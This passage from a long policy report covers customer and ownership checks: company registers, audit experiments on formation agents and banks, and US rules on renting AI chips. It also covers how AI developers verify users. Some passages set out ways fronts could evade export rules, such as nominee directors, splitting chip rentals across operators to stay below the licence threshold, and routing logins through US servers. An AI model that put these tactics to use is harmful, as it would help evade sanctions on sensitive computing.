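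Registers also need someone to check the entries. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) found that Britain's register listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven. In November 2025, Britain began requiring company directors and owners to prove their identity.

FinCEN is also loosening the rules on what American banks must ask their own customers, which the exemption did not change. Until February 2026, a bank had to identify a company's owners every time the company opened another account. Now it has to do so only when the company opens its first account, when the bank learns something that casts doubt on the earlier answer, or when the bank's own risk procedures require it. On 17 November FinCEN proposed to write this change into the rule. It also proposed to confirm that banks may ask about owners' immigration status and right to work, and to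 stop banks from accepting a taxpayer number in place of a Social Security number. Comments are due by 19 January 2027, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026).

WilmerHale sees little value in repeatedly collecting the same information, and for most companies that is surely right. But if a company changed owners between opening one account and the next, the second application used to give the bank a chance to find out. The head of the FDIC, a bank regulator, said that more flexibility would let banks concentrate on the greatest threats (2026). The immigration changes would do little about a front such as Larkfield, whose nominees could be American citizens.

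### Writing to 3,773 company-formation agents

In *Global Shell Games*, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers to test how often businesses that should check their customers actually do. The rules don't show whether businesses follow them, and prosecution counts leave out violators who were never caught. The researchers invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 email approaches to 3,773 company-formation agents and law firms in 182 countries, mostly in 2010 and 2011. Each consultant wanted a company, mentioned tax, liability and confidentiality, and asked which identity documents the agent needed.

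The researchers assigned the emails at random, so that any differences in the replies would reflect the customer's profile. The baseline consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. Another came from a country with a reputation for corruption and worked in government procurement. A third was a citizen of a country associated with terrorism and worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia. A fourth had the baseline profile but offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

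An agent met the international standard if it asked for a notarised or certified copy of an official photo identity document. In 48 per cent of replies, the agent did not ask for proper identification, including 22 per cent in which it asked for none at all. In the rest, the agent either asked for proper identification or turned the customer down.

The published counts for the international sample, which included only 63 American agents, give these percentages:

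| Customer | Agents that replied | Of those: asked for certified identity | Asked for weaker identity | Asked for none | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk baseline | 55 | 34 | 30 | 16 | 20 |
| Corruption risk | 46 | 33 | 30 | 19 | 18 |
| Terrorism risk | 42 | 37 | 26 | 13 | 24 |
| Offers extra money | 50 | 28 | 35 | 12 | 25 |

Findley and colleagues stress that agents asked the corruption-risk customer for certified documents less often than they asked the baseline customer. But most of that gap comes from agents that did not reply. Those that replied asked both customers for certified documents at almost the same rate. Agents seem to have reacted to a worrying customer mainly by ignoring the email. That gives some protection, but the rules intend riskier customers to face more questions.

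The differences between countries were much larger. The researchers calculated that a customer would have to approach, on average, about 25 agents in tax havens, 12 in developing countries and 8 in rich ones before one offered a company with no identification. None of the agents approached in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas made such an offer. In the separate American sample, fewer than a quarter of approaches got a reply, but 41.5 per cent of the agents who replied asked for no identification, and only ten met the full standard. *Anonymous shell companies*, by Allred, Findley and colleagues, found the same order in an analysis of 1,639 firms, with those in rich countries the least compliant.

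The havens had come under heavy foreign pressure to regulate their agents, while many countries, including the United States, did not license theirs at all. The experiment gives some reason to think customer checks can work, since several places that licensed and audited agents had nearly perfect records, and some of them were small and not especially rich. A warning could also help if the agent took the enforcer seriously. When the email mentioned the US tax authority, the share of American agents offering a company without identification fell from 11 to 8 per cent.

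The experiment tested only whether agents asked for documents. Larkfield's nominees could send a notarised passport the same afternoon, and the agent would count as fully compliant. The results therefore measure how often agents do the easy part of the check, but they don't measure how well it works on a prepared applicant.

The researchers repeated the exercise in 2020 and 2021, after a decade of new ownership laws, and found no sign of improvement. The share of approaches that produced an offer without identification had risen slightly, from 8.7 to 10 per cent, and requests for certified documents had fallen from 9.7 to 5.6 per cent. Findley and colleagues caution that the pool of agents had changed, so the apparent worsening may not be real.

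### Do banks do better?

Banks are larger than company-formation agents and face much heavier penalties, so one might expect them to check customers more carefully. To test this, the same team registered twelve real companies in places ranging from New Zealand to Pakistan and the British Virgin Islands, and asked about 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries for accounts. They varied the risk and the money on offer, from $500,000 to $30 million in annual revenue, according to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021).

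Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024), in *Banking bad?*, report that banks distinguished little, if at all, between high-risk and low-risk companies. Signs of terrorist financing did lead to more refusals and more unanswered inquiries. But according to ICIJ, about a third of the replies that asked for identification did not say it had to be the beneficial owner's. Any representative's passport would have been enough, so Larkfield could have sent a nominee's.

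Strangers don't usually open business accounts by email, and a bank that replies briefly may ask much more before any money moves. Even so, the results don't fit well with the idea that banks weigh each customer's risk. Findley and colleagues think organisations fall into routines and send everyone the same script. This also explains why the data show no sign of greed. Marcus Pleyer, then FATF's president, complained in 2021 that most banks and companies took "a basic tick-box approach".

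Regulators have found similar lapses in banks' files. In 2011 Britain's financial regulator found that over half of the banks it examined had failed to make the required extra checks on high-risk customers. Some staff explained that a customer was "very nice" or came "from a respectable family" (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, *Behavioral Institutionalism*, 2021).

Monitoring can fail just as badly. When TD Bank pleaded guilty to American charges in October 2024, prosecutors said it had left 92 per cent of its transaction volume unmonitored for about six years. One launderer moved more than $470 million through the bank and gave its employees gift cards worth over $57,000, so some of the people who might have noticed had a reason to overlook the transfers.

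### What the checks achieve and cost

Most alerts do not lead to a report. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, published a survey of 19 of them. In a year they had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed some 640,000 suspicious-activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Law enforcement typically followed up with the bank on about 4 per cent of the reports, which implies roughly one follow-up for every 600 alerts, though investigators may use a report without contacting the bank.

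The direct cost to a bank is smaller than the complaints suggest. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, studied eleven American banks and found that anti-money-laundering work took about 2 per cent of operating expenses at the three smallest and less than 1 per cent at the three largest. A small bank pays proportionally more because it needs roughly the same procedures but has fewer customers to spread the cost over. The same would probably be true of a small server distributor.

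The researcher Ronald Pol estimated in 2020 that the worldwide anti-money-laundering system affects less than 0.1 per cent of criminals' money and costs more than a hundred times what it recovers. His estimate relies on a guess at how much money criminals launder, because nobody knows the true total. It also measures success mainly by the sums that governments seize. A check that recovers no money may still be worth having if it makes a criminal give up or leaves a record that is later used to convict him.

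The system seems mainly to produce records. In 2025 the US tax authority's criminal investigators said that the main suspect appeared in a report from a bank or another business in about 87 per cent of the cases they had recommended for prosecution over three years. Many of those reports were probably routine notices of large cash payments, and the investigators may already have identified the suspect. Even so, a bank's records can help convict a launderer whom the bank failed to stop. This would be less reassuring to a chip seller, because a court can confiscate laundered money years later but cannot undo the training of a model on smuggled chips.

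### Forty fronts among two thousand suspects

Even a good check would produce mostly false alarms, because fronts are rare. Suppose a seller has 100,000 business customers, of which 50 are fronts, and its check catches 80 per cent of fronts and wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest customers. That is probably better than most real checks. The check would catch 40 fronts, miss 10, and flag 1,999 of the 99,950 honest customers. About one in 51 of the 2,039 flagged customers would be a front.

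Reviewing those files at four hours each would take more than 8,000 hours, or about five people working full time for a year, and finding each front would take about 200 hours. If each file needs two full days, the seller needs nearly 20 people. An analyst would clear about 50 honest companies for every front, and after a few months would probably be tempted to skim. The tick-box habit that FATF's president complained about may have as much to do with how rare fronts are as with laziness.

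If the seller refuses everyone it flags, it turns away 50 honest customers for each front company it stops. Those customers will tend to be new, small, foreign-owned or based in a country with a smuggling problem, because these are among the warning signs. Banks have often responded to similar odds by dropping whole groups of customers, such as money-transfer firms and charities that work in war zones. A chip seller could do the same to small cloud companies in Malaysia, most of which are presumably legitimate.

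Making the check more sensitive would help far less than reducing its false alarms. If it caught all 50 fronts but still flagged 2 per cent of honest customers, only one flagged customer in 41 would be a front. If it caught 40 fronts but flagged only 0.2 per cent of honest customers, or 200 of them, one flagged customer in six would be a front.

One way to get there is to add a second check that relies on different evidence, such as a visit to the data centre. Suppose that, among the flagged companies, the visit exposes 90 per cent of the fronts and wrongly fails 5 per cent of the honest ones. The seller's final list then has 36 fronts and 100 honest customers, so about a quarter of the companies on it are fronts. But the seller has to make 2,039 visits, and these figures hold only if the two checks fail for different reasons, so a second look at the same ownership chart would add almost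 nothing.

The seller could also check only the customers who place large orders. If there are 2,000 of them, including 40 of the 50 fronts, the original check would catch 32 fronts and wrongly flag 39 honest companies. The staff would have 71 files to read, nearly half of them on fronts. But the seller would miss the ten fronts that buy in small quantities, and others may learn to order less at a time. This could still be worthwhile for chip sellers, since training a leading model takes thousands of chips. It would suit AI developers less well, since distillation campaigns can rely on small accounts.

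All these figures are calculated as if there were only one seller. A front that one seller refuses can apply to another, as the researchers' imaginary customer did when shopping for a company. If each seller's check independently catches 80 per cent of fronts, a front needs five attempts on average, and almost half of all fronts will get through within three. Sellers could make this harder by telling one another whom they have refused, but then one mistaken refusal might leave an honest company with no supplier.

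## Rented computing power and the rules for data centres

A company that is barred from buying AI chips and can't deceive sellers with a front company can rent time on someone else's chips instead. For example, a data-centre operator in Malaysia can buy servers for its own business and rent them to a customer in Shanghai, who uses them over the internet. Until November 2026 such rentals were usually lawful, so a Chinese company often didn't need to hide its identity.

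### Why renting did not count as exporting

Export law controls goods, software and technology. In its 2009 and 2014 opinions, BIS treated computing capacity supplied over a network as a service, which falls outside those categories. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* points out that a data centre could therefore serve customers in countries that could not receive the same hardware without a licence.

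This position was reasonable at the time, because someone who rents a computer can't resell it or build it into a weapon, and the owner can switch it off. But a company that rents a computer to train an AI model can download the weights when the rental ends. After that, switching off the computer doesn't take the model away from the company.

Renting was never lawful for every purpose. In May 2025 BIS warned chip exporters and cloud companies that they might need a licence if they knew a customer's model would serve Chinese military intelligence or help make weapons of mass destruction. BIS went further in its November 2026 rule, where, according to Morrison Foerster, it makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely. Operators that relied on the old opinions may therefore have to defend deals they thought were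 safe.

### Open renting and renting through a front

Some Chinese companies rented computing power under their own names. The Information reported in 2024 that ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, was using Nvidia chips rented from Oracle in the United States. Megaspeed reportedly served Alibaba in much the same way from Southeast Asia.

INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai, got access to newer chips in Indonesia. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had spent around $100 million on about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for INF Tech to use. The seller was Aivres, the Californian server company owned by Inspur. Indosat was a real operator that kept the machines in its own country, and the arrangement could work without anybody lying about the customer.

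In June 2025 the same newspaper described a less open case, in which four Chinese engineers flew to Kuala Lumpur with 60 hard drives of training data because sending it over the internet would have taken months and might have attracted attention. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips. It first signed the lease through a subsidiary in Singapore, but Nvidia and its vendors were starting to ask more questions there. At the data centre's suggestion, the employer set up a Malaysian company with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as its parent.

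The Malaysian company looks like a front, even though the law probably allowed its Chinese owner to rent the servers directly. The data-centre operator had proposed the arrangement, so it wasn't deceived. But Nvidia and the server vendors might have been misled, and they could have refused to supply an operator that had Chinese customers, whether or not the law required it.

Small customers have used intermediaries too. Reuters found in August 2024 that Shenzhen University had spent about $28,000 on an Amazon cloud account, bought through a Chinese reseller, to use A100 and H100 chips. Amazon's customer was the reseller, so a check on the reseller would not have shown who was using the chips unless Amazon asked it.

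The 2026 dispute over access to chips in Thailand by Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, depends on a similar distinction. If Moonshot rented time on servers that a Thai operator had bought for its own business, the rental was probably lawful before November. If somebody bought the servers on Moonshot's behalf, the seller would have needed a licence, because since November 2023 the chip rules have depended on where the buyer is headquartered. A long lease of all the machines in a building to one customer can be hard to tell from a purchase on that customer's behalf, and the operator's books may not show which it was.

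### Earlier attempts to make cloud companies check

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies check their foreign customers much as banks do. A provider would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment and internet addresses, and verify its identity. The provider would also have had to identify any beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owned at least 25 per cent of the customer or substantially controlled it. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to run similar checks, which might have revealed Shenzhen University behind its intermediary.

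In the invented case of Larkfield Cloud, a Delaware company whose Chinese lender decides what it buys, "substantial control" could cover whoever at the lender gives the instructions, even though that person owns no shares. But the full check applied only to foreign customers. A provider would have had to take reasonable care over a customer's claim to be American, and Larkfield could support that claim with its American registration and could easily find American nominees.

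Providers would also have had to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could be used for malicious hacking. The October 2023 executive order behind this duty set a provisional threshold of 10^26 computing operations. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports. The identification duty comes from an order Trump signed in January 2021, so the department could still complete that half of the proposal, but it doesn't appear to have done so. As of December 2026, American cloud companies seem to have no general legal duty to identify their foreign customers.

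The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 dealt with rented computing power mainly by controlling where the chips went. It would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, with exemptions for close allies and caps on most other countries. An operator that wanted more chips than the cap allowed could apply for approved status, which required it to meet security and reporting conditions. BIS dropped the rule in May 2025 and took eighteen months to replace it.

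The Remote Access Security Act would change the underlying law to let BIS control remote access to an item as it controls the item's export. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22 and sent it to the Senate. The bill would give BIS a firmer basis for regulating a rental inside the United States, where no chip crosses a border.

### What buyers of H200 chips must promise

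In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security made a customer check a condition of sale when it eased its policy on H200 exports to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved license applications for these exports to case-by-case review, but only for exporters that meet several conditions. One of them limits the total computing power an exporter may sell to China in a given chip to half of what it sells to American customers in the same chip.

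The Bureau of Industry and Security says the buyer must use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from accessing the chips remotely. The applicant must also list any remote users located in, or with an ultimate parent headquartered in, China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba or Venezuela. A third-party laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States.

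The laboratory can confirm that the boxes contain H200s and nothing faster, but it can't check the buyer. BIS depends on a Chinese cloud company to screen its customers for the American government and turn away the Chinese military, among others. The company earns money from every customer it accepts and might find it very hard to refuse the military. American officials would also struggle to discover that the screening had failed, because they need the Chinese commerce ministry's cooperation to inspect a site in China.

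In February 2026 David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told a House committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August. According to James (*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026), US licences allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside mainland China.

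That last condition is puzzling, because BIS reviews sales to Chinese companies in third countries more strictly than sales to China itself. The condition would be consistent with this policy if the chips went to Hong Kong, which is outside the mainland but counts as part of China under American export rules.

### The rule of November 2026

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is the first to restrict large rentals as such. It does so by controlling the chips that make the rentals possible, which BIS could do without waiting for Congress. BIS did not reverse its earlier opinion that a rental is not an export. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", because an executive order required agencies to change the term.

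Anyone who exports advanced chips, or moves them between or within foreign countries, now needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips are for a data centre that will supply more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country such as China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. The Bureau of Industry and Security includes "direct or indirect access", so an operator that knows about a Chinese customer can't avoid the rule by supplying it through a reseller.

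According to Morrison Foerster, the rule adds up computing power across "linked data centres", which are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't avoid the threshold simply by putting half the chips in another building.

The rule also applies to chips that are already installed. Suppose a Thai operator buys 2,000 chips to serve local hospitals, loses the contract and offers the capacity to a company in Shenzhen. The original exporter did nothing wrong, but the operator now needs a licence for the change of use. It needs one even if it bought the chips second-hand from someone who had no dealings with the exporter. It also needs one if a Taiwanese factory built the server, because this rule, unlike many export rules, doesn't exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of American content.

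BIS could still grant a licence. It will review applications case by case, so a Chinese company that wants to rent a cluster in Jakarta could get a more lenient review than one that wants to buy the same cluster. BIS may think renting is safer because the cluster's owner can end the lease, but the officer who approves the lease needs to be confident that the owner would do so.

Operators that already supplied more than the threshold when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to companies planning to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips, but less so to those planning to run their current machines until they wear out.

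The rental rule requires no licence for computing power used for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the videos or products that users see. ByteDance clearly benefits, since recommending videos is TikTok's main business. BIS says these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. But the same chips can also train language models, and an operator that leases out whole servers may not be able to tell which task a customer is running.

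A separate rule requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will rent the computing power. American-headquartered companies are exempt if they file reports, which are due monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption covers only this rule, so an exempt cloud company can put chips in Johor, Malaysia, without a licence but must still apply for one before renting a large cluster there to Alibaba.

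### How much computing power escapes the rule

An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so it takes 759 of them to cross the threshold. It takes far fewer of the newer chips.

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Most chips allowed without a licence |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,824 | 758 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 333 |
| B300 (later Blackwell) | 60,000 | 200 |

Nvidia's large rack systems hold 72 chips each, and it takes three racks of the B300 generation to exceed the limit.

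DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, which was among the best open models at the start of 2025, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. At that rate, a Chinese company could train a similar model on 758 rented H100s in 153 days, without the chips' owner needing a licence. At $2 per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek used in its own estimate, the rental would cost less than $6 million.

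The B300 figure overstates how useful that chip would be for such a project. Its high TPP comes from calculations with very short, four-bit numbers, which suit running a finished model better than training one. DeepSeek trained V3 mostly with eight-bit numbers. In eight-bit calculations, 200 B300s match roughly 450 to 500 H100s, so the same job would take about eight months.

Neither cluster could train a leading model of late 2026 quickly enough to be useful. If the H100s achieved 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, a common rough assumption, they would need more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations at which the 2024 proposal would have required a report. But a customer could use either cluster to adapt an existing open model for hacking or military planning in days or weeks, and then run it for many users. The threshold limits how much capacity a customer may rent at any one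 time, but not how long they may keep it.

The rule would have covered the most prominent past rentals. INF Tech's 2,300 chips in Indonesia have a combined TPP of around 83 million, based on the B200's TPP, which is nearly seven times the threshold. If each of the 300 servers in Malaysia held eight H100s, their combined TPP was about 38 million. Shenzhen University's $28,000 account would have been far below the threshold.

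### Hidden parents, split orders and operators that do not ask

Suppose Larkfield rents 2,000 H100s from a Malaysian operator and gives the passwords to the Chinese firm that controls Larkfield. Under the headquarters test, Larkfield is based in Delaware. The ultimate-parent test doesn't clearly make it Chinese either, since the Chinese firm is a lender and owns no shares. But the operator is still supplying computing power "for" a Chinese company, so it would need a licence if it knew the facts.

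The difficulty is knowing who the customers are. In the summary of its rule, BIS says that data centres, foundries and chip exporters must perform "robust due diligence", including on "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the restricted countries. This is broader than the American bank rule in one way, because the summary mentions control alongside ownership and sets no 25 per cent minimum, but it gives less guidance on how to investigate. An operator that collects only Larkfield's share register and its directors' passports will find no link to China, though it might find one in the loan agreement if it asks for a copy and Larkfield provides it.

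Unlike a chip seller or a bank, an operator can also see where its customers log in from, and when and in what language they ask for technical help. It can also see how steadily they use the chips, without reading their data. A training run keeps thousands of chips busy at a steady rate for weeks, whereas a company that really rents to small businesses, as Larkfield says it does, would have uneven traffic from many users. A careful front could hide where it logs in from by routing the connection through a server in the United States, but it would have more trouble imitating the traffic of several hundred small businesses.

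A company that doesn't want to lie could split its order, renting 700 H100s under its own name from each of three unrelated operators, in Malaysia, Japan and Brazil. Each rental comes to about 11.1 million TPP, so none needs a licence under the rental rule. The company would have 2,100 chips in total, slightly more than the 2,048 that DeepSeek used for V3.

The linked-data-centre test might cover this if the customer joined the three sites into one system, but the operators wouldn't necessarily know the sites were linked. Training a single model across distant sites is slower and more awkward than using one building, but the customer could avoid this by running a separate project at each site. Somebody would have to add up rentals across companies to detect the split, and operators are reluctant to tell competitors who their customers are. BIS could collect the figures itself, much as it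 already collects reports from American exporters.

It is also unclear whether an operator with several Chinese customers must count them together towards the threshold, because BIS's explanation refers in one place to "an entity" and in another to "companies". Two Chinese start-ups with 400 H100s each would put the operator over the limit if customers are counted together, but even twenty would not if they are counted separately. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider raising this question in their comments to BIS, due by 19 January 2027, and advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the capacity that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Separating it may be sensible compliance, but it could also keep some Chinese rentals under the threshold.

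An operator that deliberately asks nothing is in a weaker legal position, since "knowledge" in export law includes wilful avoidance of the facts. A prosecutor could cite as evidence a customer with a Beijing telephone number and a lease for a whole hall of servers. But a Malaysian company with no American staff or assets may not worry much about American prosecution. BIS would have to put the company on the Entity List or press its suppliers to stop selling to it, and neither step would do much about the chips the company already has. The company would probably suffer more if its suppliers also stopped providing repairs and software updates.

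### Objections to the rule

Cloud companies in Southeast Asia have the most reason to complain. In August, *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (Wang, 2026) reported that such limits could increase their compliance requirements. The final rule also puts them at a disadvantage to American competitors, because a Malaysian operator that serves only Malaysian customers now needs a licence for its chips, while an American company building in Malaysia doesn't.

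BIS can correctly reply that American companies are easier to investigate and punish, but that doesn't help an honest Malaysian company waiting for a licence. Malaysia had also tried to deal with diversion itself by requiring permits, from July 2025, for exports of American AI chips from its territory. Faster licences for operators that accept regular inspections would meet some of this objection without giving up much control.

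Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) also questions the choice of countries, and some evidence supports that doubt. C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, but only Malaysia is on the new list. The shipments were worth just $13.4 million in total, so BIS may have had better evidence about where the large quantities go. The commerce secretary can add countries later, but smugglers can also change countries, probably faster than the secretary can add them.

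China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the day after BIS released the rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). BIS says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter chip controls. A host country that trades heavily with both China and the United States could therefore face pressure from each.

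A stronger argument for allowing Chinese companies to rent computing power is that chips in a Malaysian data centre can be inspected and disconnected, unlike chips smuggled into Shenzhen. If the rule stops these companies from renting lawfully, some will presumably turn to smugglers and others to Huawei. In an article on the H200, James argues that Chinese-made chips had taken over much of Nvidia's market in China by August.

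This argument works best for ordinary commercial use, where the main American loss is a customer. It works less well for training a powerful model, because the customer keeps the weights after the operator cuts off its access. In principle, a licence could reflect this difference by allowing a Chinese company to run models on rented chips but not to train large ones. The operator would then have to check what its customer was doing with the chips, which is much harder than checking who the customer is.

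### Can BIS enforce it?

All of this adds work for a small agency. In 2023, according to the Center for a New American Security, BIS had a single export control officer for the whole of Southeast Asia and Australia. Congress has since raised the bureau's annual budget from $191 million to $235 million for 2026, and Peters told the House committee in February that the government was stepping up efforts against chip smuggling. But the bureau must now license ordinary chip sales to five more countries and judge the ownership of data centres' customers around the world.

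According to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, not by BIS. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The Treasury has long experience of tracing ownership for its financial sanctions, but BIS officers will have to answer the questions about aggregation and linked sites that the text leaves open.

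The new work may be manageable in one respect, because there can't be very many clusters above the threshold. Each needs a building, a large electricity supply and a supplier, so BIS can find one without tracking individual chips. A few dozen trained inspectors with access to customer lists could probably cover most of the large sites in the five countries. They would need the host governments' permission and would have to make repeat visits, because an operator can change its customers quickly.

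The early H200 licences give less reason for confidence. In 2026 the Trump administration cleared New Matrix, a Chinese company, to build H200 chips into AI computers. In November of that year, *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi* (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026), a New York Times investigation published in Turkish translation, described a visit to the company's registered address in a new industrial park on the north-western edge of Beijing. The address was an empty grey shell with wires hanging where the lights should have been. New Matrix was 17 months old and wasn't listed in the building's directory.

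*爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」* (彭, 2026) reports that the park's property managers said they had no record of New Matrix. Corporate filings linked New Matrix's owner to a Chinese private equity fund, reportedly Wise Road, that the United States blacklisted in 2024. Two analysts thought New Matrix might be a front for companies connected with the fund. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* describes a second approved company with similar problems.

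An empty registered office doesn't prove that New Matrix is a front. Companies often register at one address and work at another, and a new company may not have moved in yet. Nobody has shown publicly that any of its chips were diverted. The link to the fund may not have barred the sale, since BIS has suspended its 50 per cent rule on affiliates. But a licensing officer reviewing the sale case by case could have treated the empty office and the link to the fund as reasons to ask more questions.

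The officers may not have had time to ask them. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, pressed staff to speed up approvals of H200 sales to China, according to three unnamed people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. If they are right, hiring more officers would only partly solve the problem. The published accounts don't show whether BIS knew that the New Matrix address was empty. The reporters found out by visiting it and speaking to the building's managers.

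## How AI developers verify their users

BIS can send an officer to check whether a chip buyer has an office, but AI developers have far too many customers to visit. They have to verify customers online, often within minutes, and most customers would prefer not to be checked.

A developer may want to know four things about a user: whether there is a real person behind the account, which organisation that person represents, who owns the organisation, and whether the user should have access to a particular capability, such as finding security flaws in software. Larkfield Cloud, the fictional Delaware front company controlled by its Chinese lender, could answer questions about the first three as easily as it answered the bank's. It would have more trouble explaining why a company that rents out computers needs a model that can write working cyberattacks.

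### OpenAI's two kinds of check

In April 2025 OpenAI introduced an identity check for organisations that wanted to use its advanced models through the API, which lets a customer's own software use a model. At first, one identity document could verify only one organisation every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). Each person can now verify only one account or organisation, according to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*. This limit should hardly affect an honest customer, but a proxy service with 20,000 accounts would need documents from 20,000 people to verify them all.

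The applicant photographs an original government document and may have to take a selfie. OpenAI rejects scans and screenshots, which should make passport images like those stolen from Coinbase harder to use. A business may have to supply its legal name, address, registration or tax number, official documents, and proof that the applicant can act for it. OpenAI may compare these with government records. Its published list doesn't mention the business's owners, but it includes "compliance or risk screening", which might cover them.

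An applicant who fails keeps any access they already had. OpenAI doesn't give details of its decision, and its staff can't override the result.

For cybersecurity work, OpenAI also considers whether a customer should have the capability. Its ordinary models refuse many requests about hacking, including some from people whose job is to defend computer systems. Its trusted-access programme, now called Daybreak, reduces these refusals for approved users. In August 2026 the company divided the programme into two tiers, Blue and Red, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). Blue covers defensive work such as analysing malware, while Red covers authorised attacks to test a system and comes with specialised models. The newest of these models, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval.

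Individuals can apply only for Blue. They need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key (a small device for signing in). OpenAI doesn't accept a passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager. The key makes an approved account harder to sell, because the seller has to hand over the device as well as the password. It wouldn't stop a dishonest user from signing in and submitting other people's requests.

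Persona, an identity-verification company, runs a "Know Your Business" check on organisations, and OpenAI then checks their eligibility and suitability itself (OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*). Such checks often cover a company's owners, but the guide doesn't specify whether Persona's does. OpenAI considers the intended use, the risks and how much the applicant could contribute to cybersecurity generally. Signing a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

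Approved organisations can't resell Daybreak or use it to serve their own customers. Those with Red must use a central sign-in system for their staff, and by default GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from internet addresses that OpenAI has approved. These conditions would hinder a proxy service even if it had passed the original check.

### Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned companies

Anthropic has put more weight on ownership than any other developer. In September 2025 it banned companies, wherever they operate, if their "ownership structures subject them to control" from places where it doesn't offer its products, such as China. The ban includes any entity more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those places. Daily Tribune's *AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) quotes an assessment that this was the first formal, public ban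 of its kind by a major American AI company.

In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic gave two main reasons for banning companies controlled from countries such as China. Governments such as China's can compel companies to share data or help intelligence services, and a subsidiary abroad may find this pressure hard to resist. A subsidiary could also use Claude to help its parent develop competing models, including through distillation. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* listed ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the companies that the ban might affect.

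The threshold is slightly higher than the one in the suspended Affiliates Rule, which covers stakes of 50 per cent or more. A Singapore business owned half by a Chinese company and half by a French one isn't over Anthropic's threshold, though Anthropic could still exclude it if the Chinese company controls it. The announcement doesn't explain how to calculate indirect ownership. If a Chinese company owns 60 per cent of a holding company that owns 60 per cent of a customer, and Anthropic multiplies the stakes as an American bank would, the Chinese company owns only 36 per cent of the customer. But it has a majority at each step and can probably decide what the customer does, so the broader test of control should cover the customer.

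Applying either test requires knowing who the owners are. Anthropic has begun to verify identities and businesses in a few situations, such as when a user wants certain capabilities or when its routine checks raise a question. An individual needs a physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anyone verifying an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*.

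None of this shows who owns the organisation. Anthropic could use the registration number to look up the owners, which would work in countries with good public registers but not for a Delaware company like Larkfield. Its help page doesn't explain how it investigates ownership. The ban at least gives Anthropic a clear reason to close a subsidiary's account once it knows about the parent. But it didn't prevent the false-account campaign that began seven months later, which Anthropic attributes to people linked to Alibaba.

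### Google and Amazon

Under Google's ordinary terms, a customer may use the Gemini API only in a region where Google offers it, and may not use it to develop competing models or to extract the models' weights (Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*). This location rule doesn't by itself exclude a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, and Google has confirmed that it serves some such subsidiaries.

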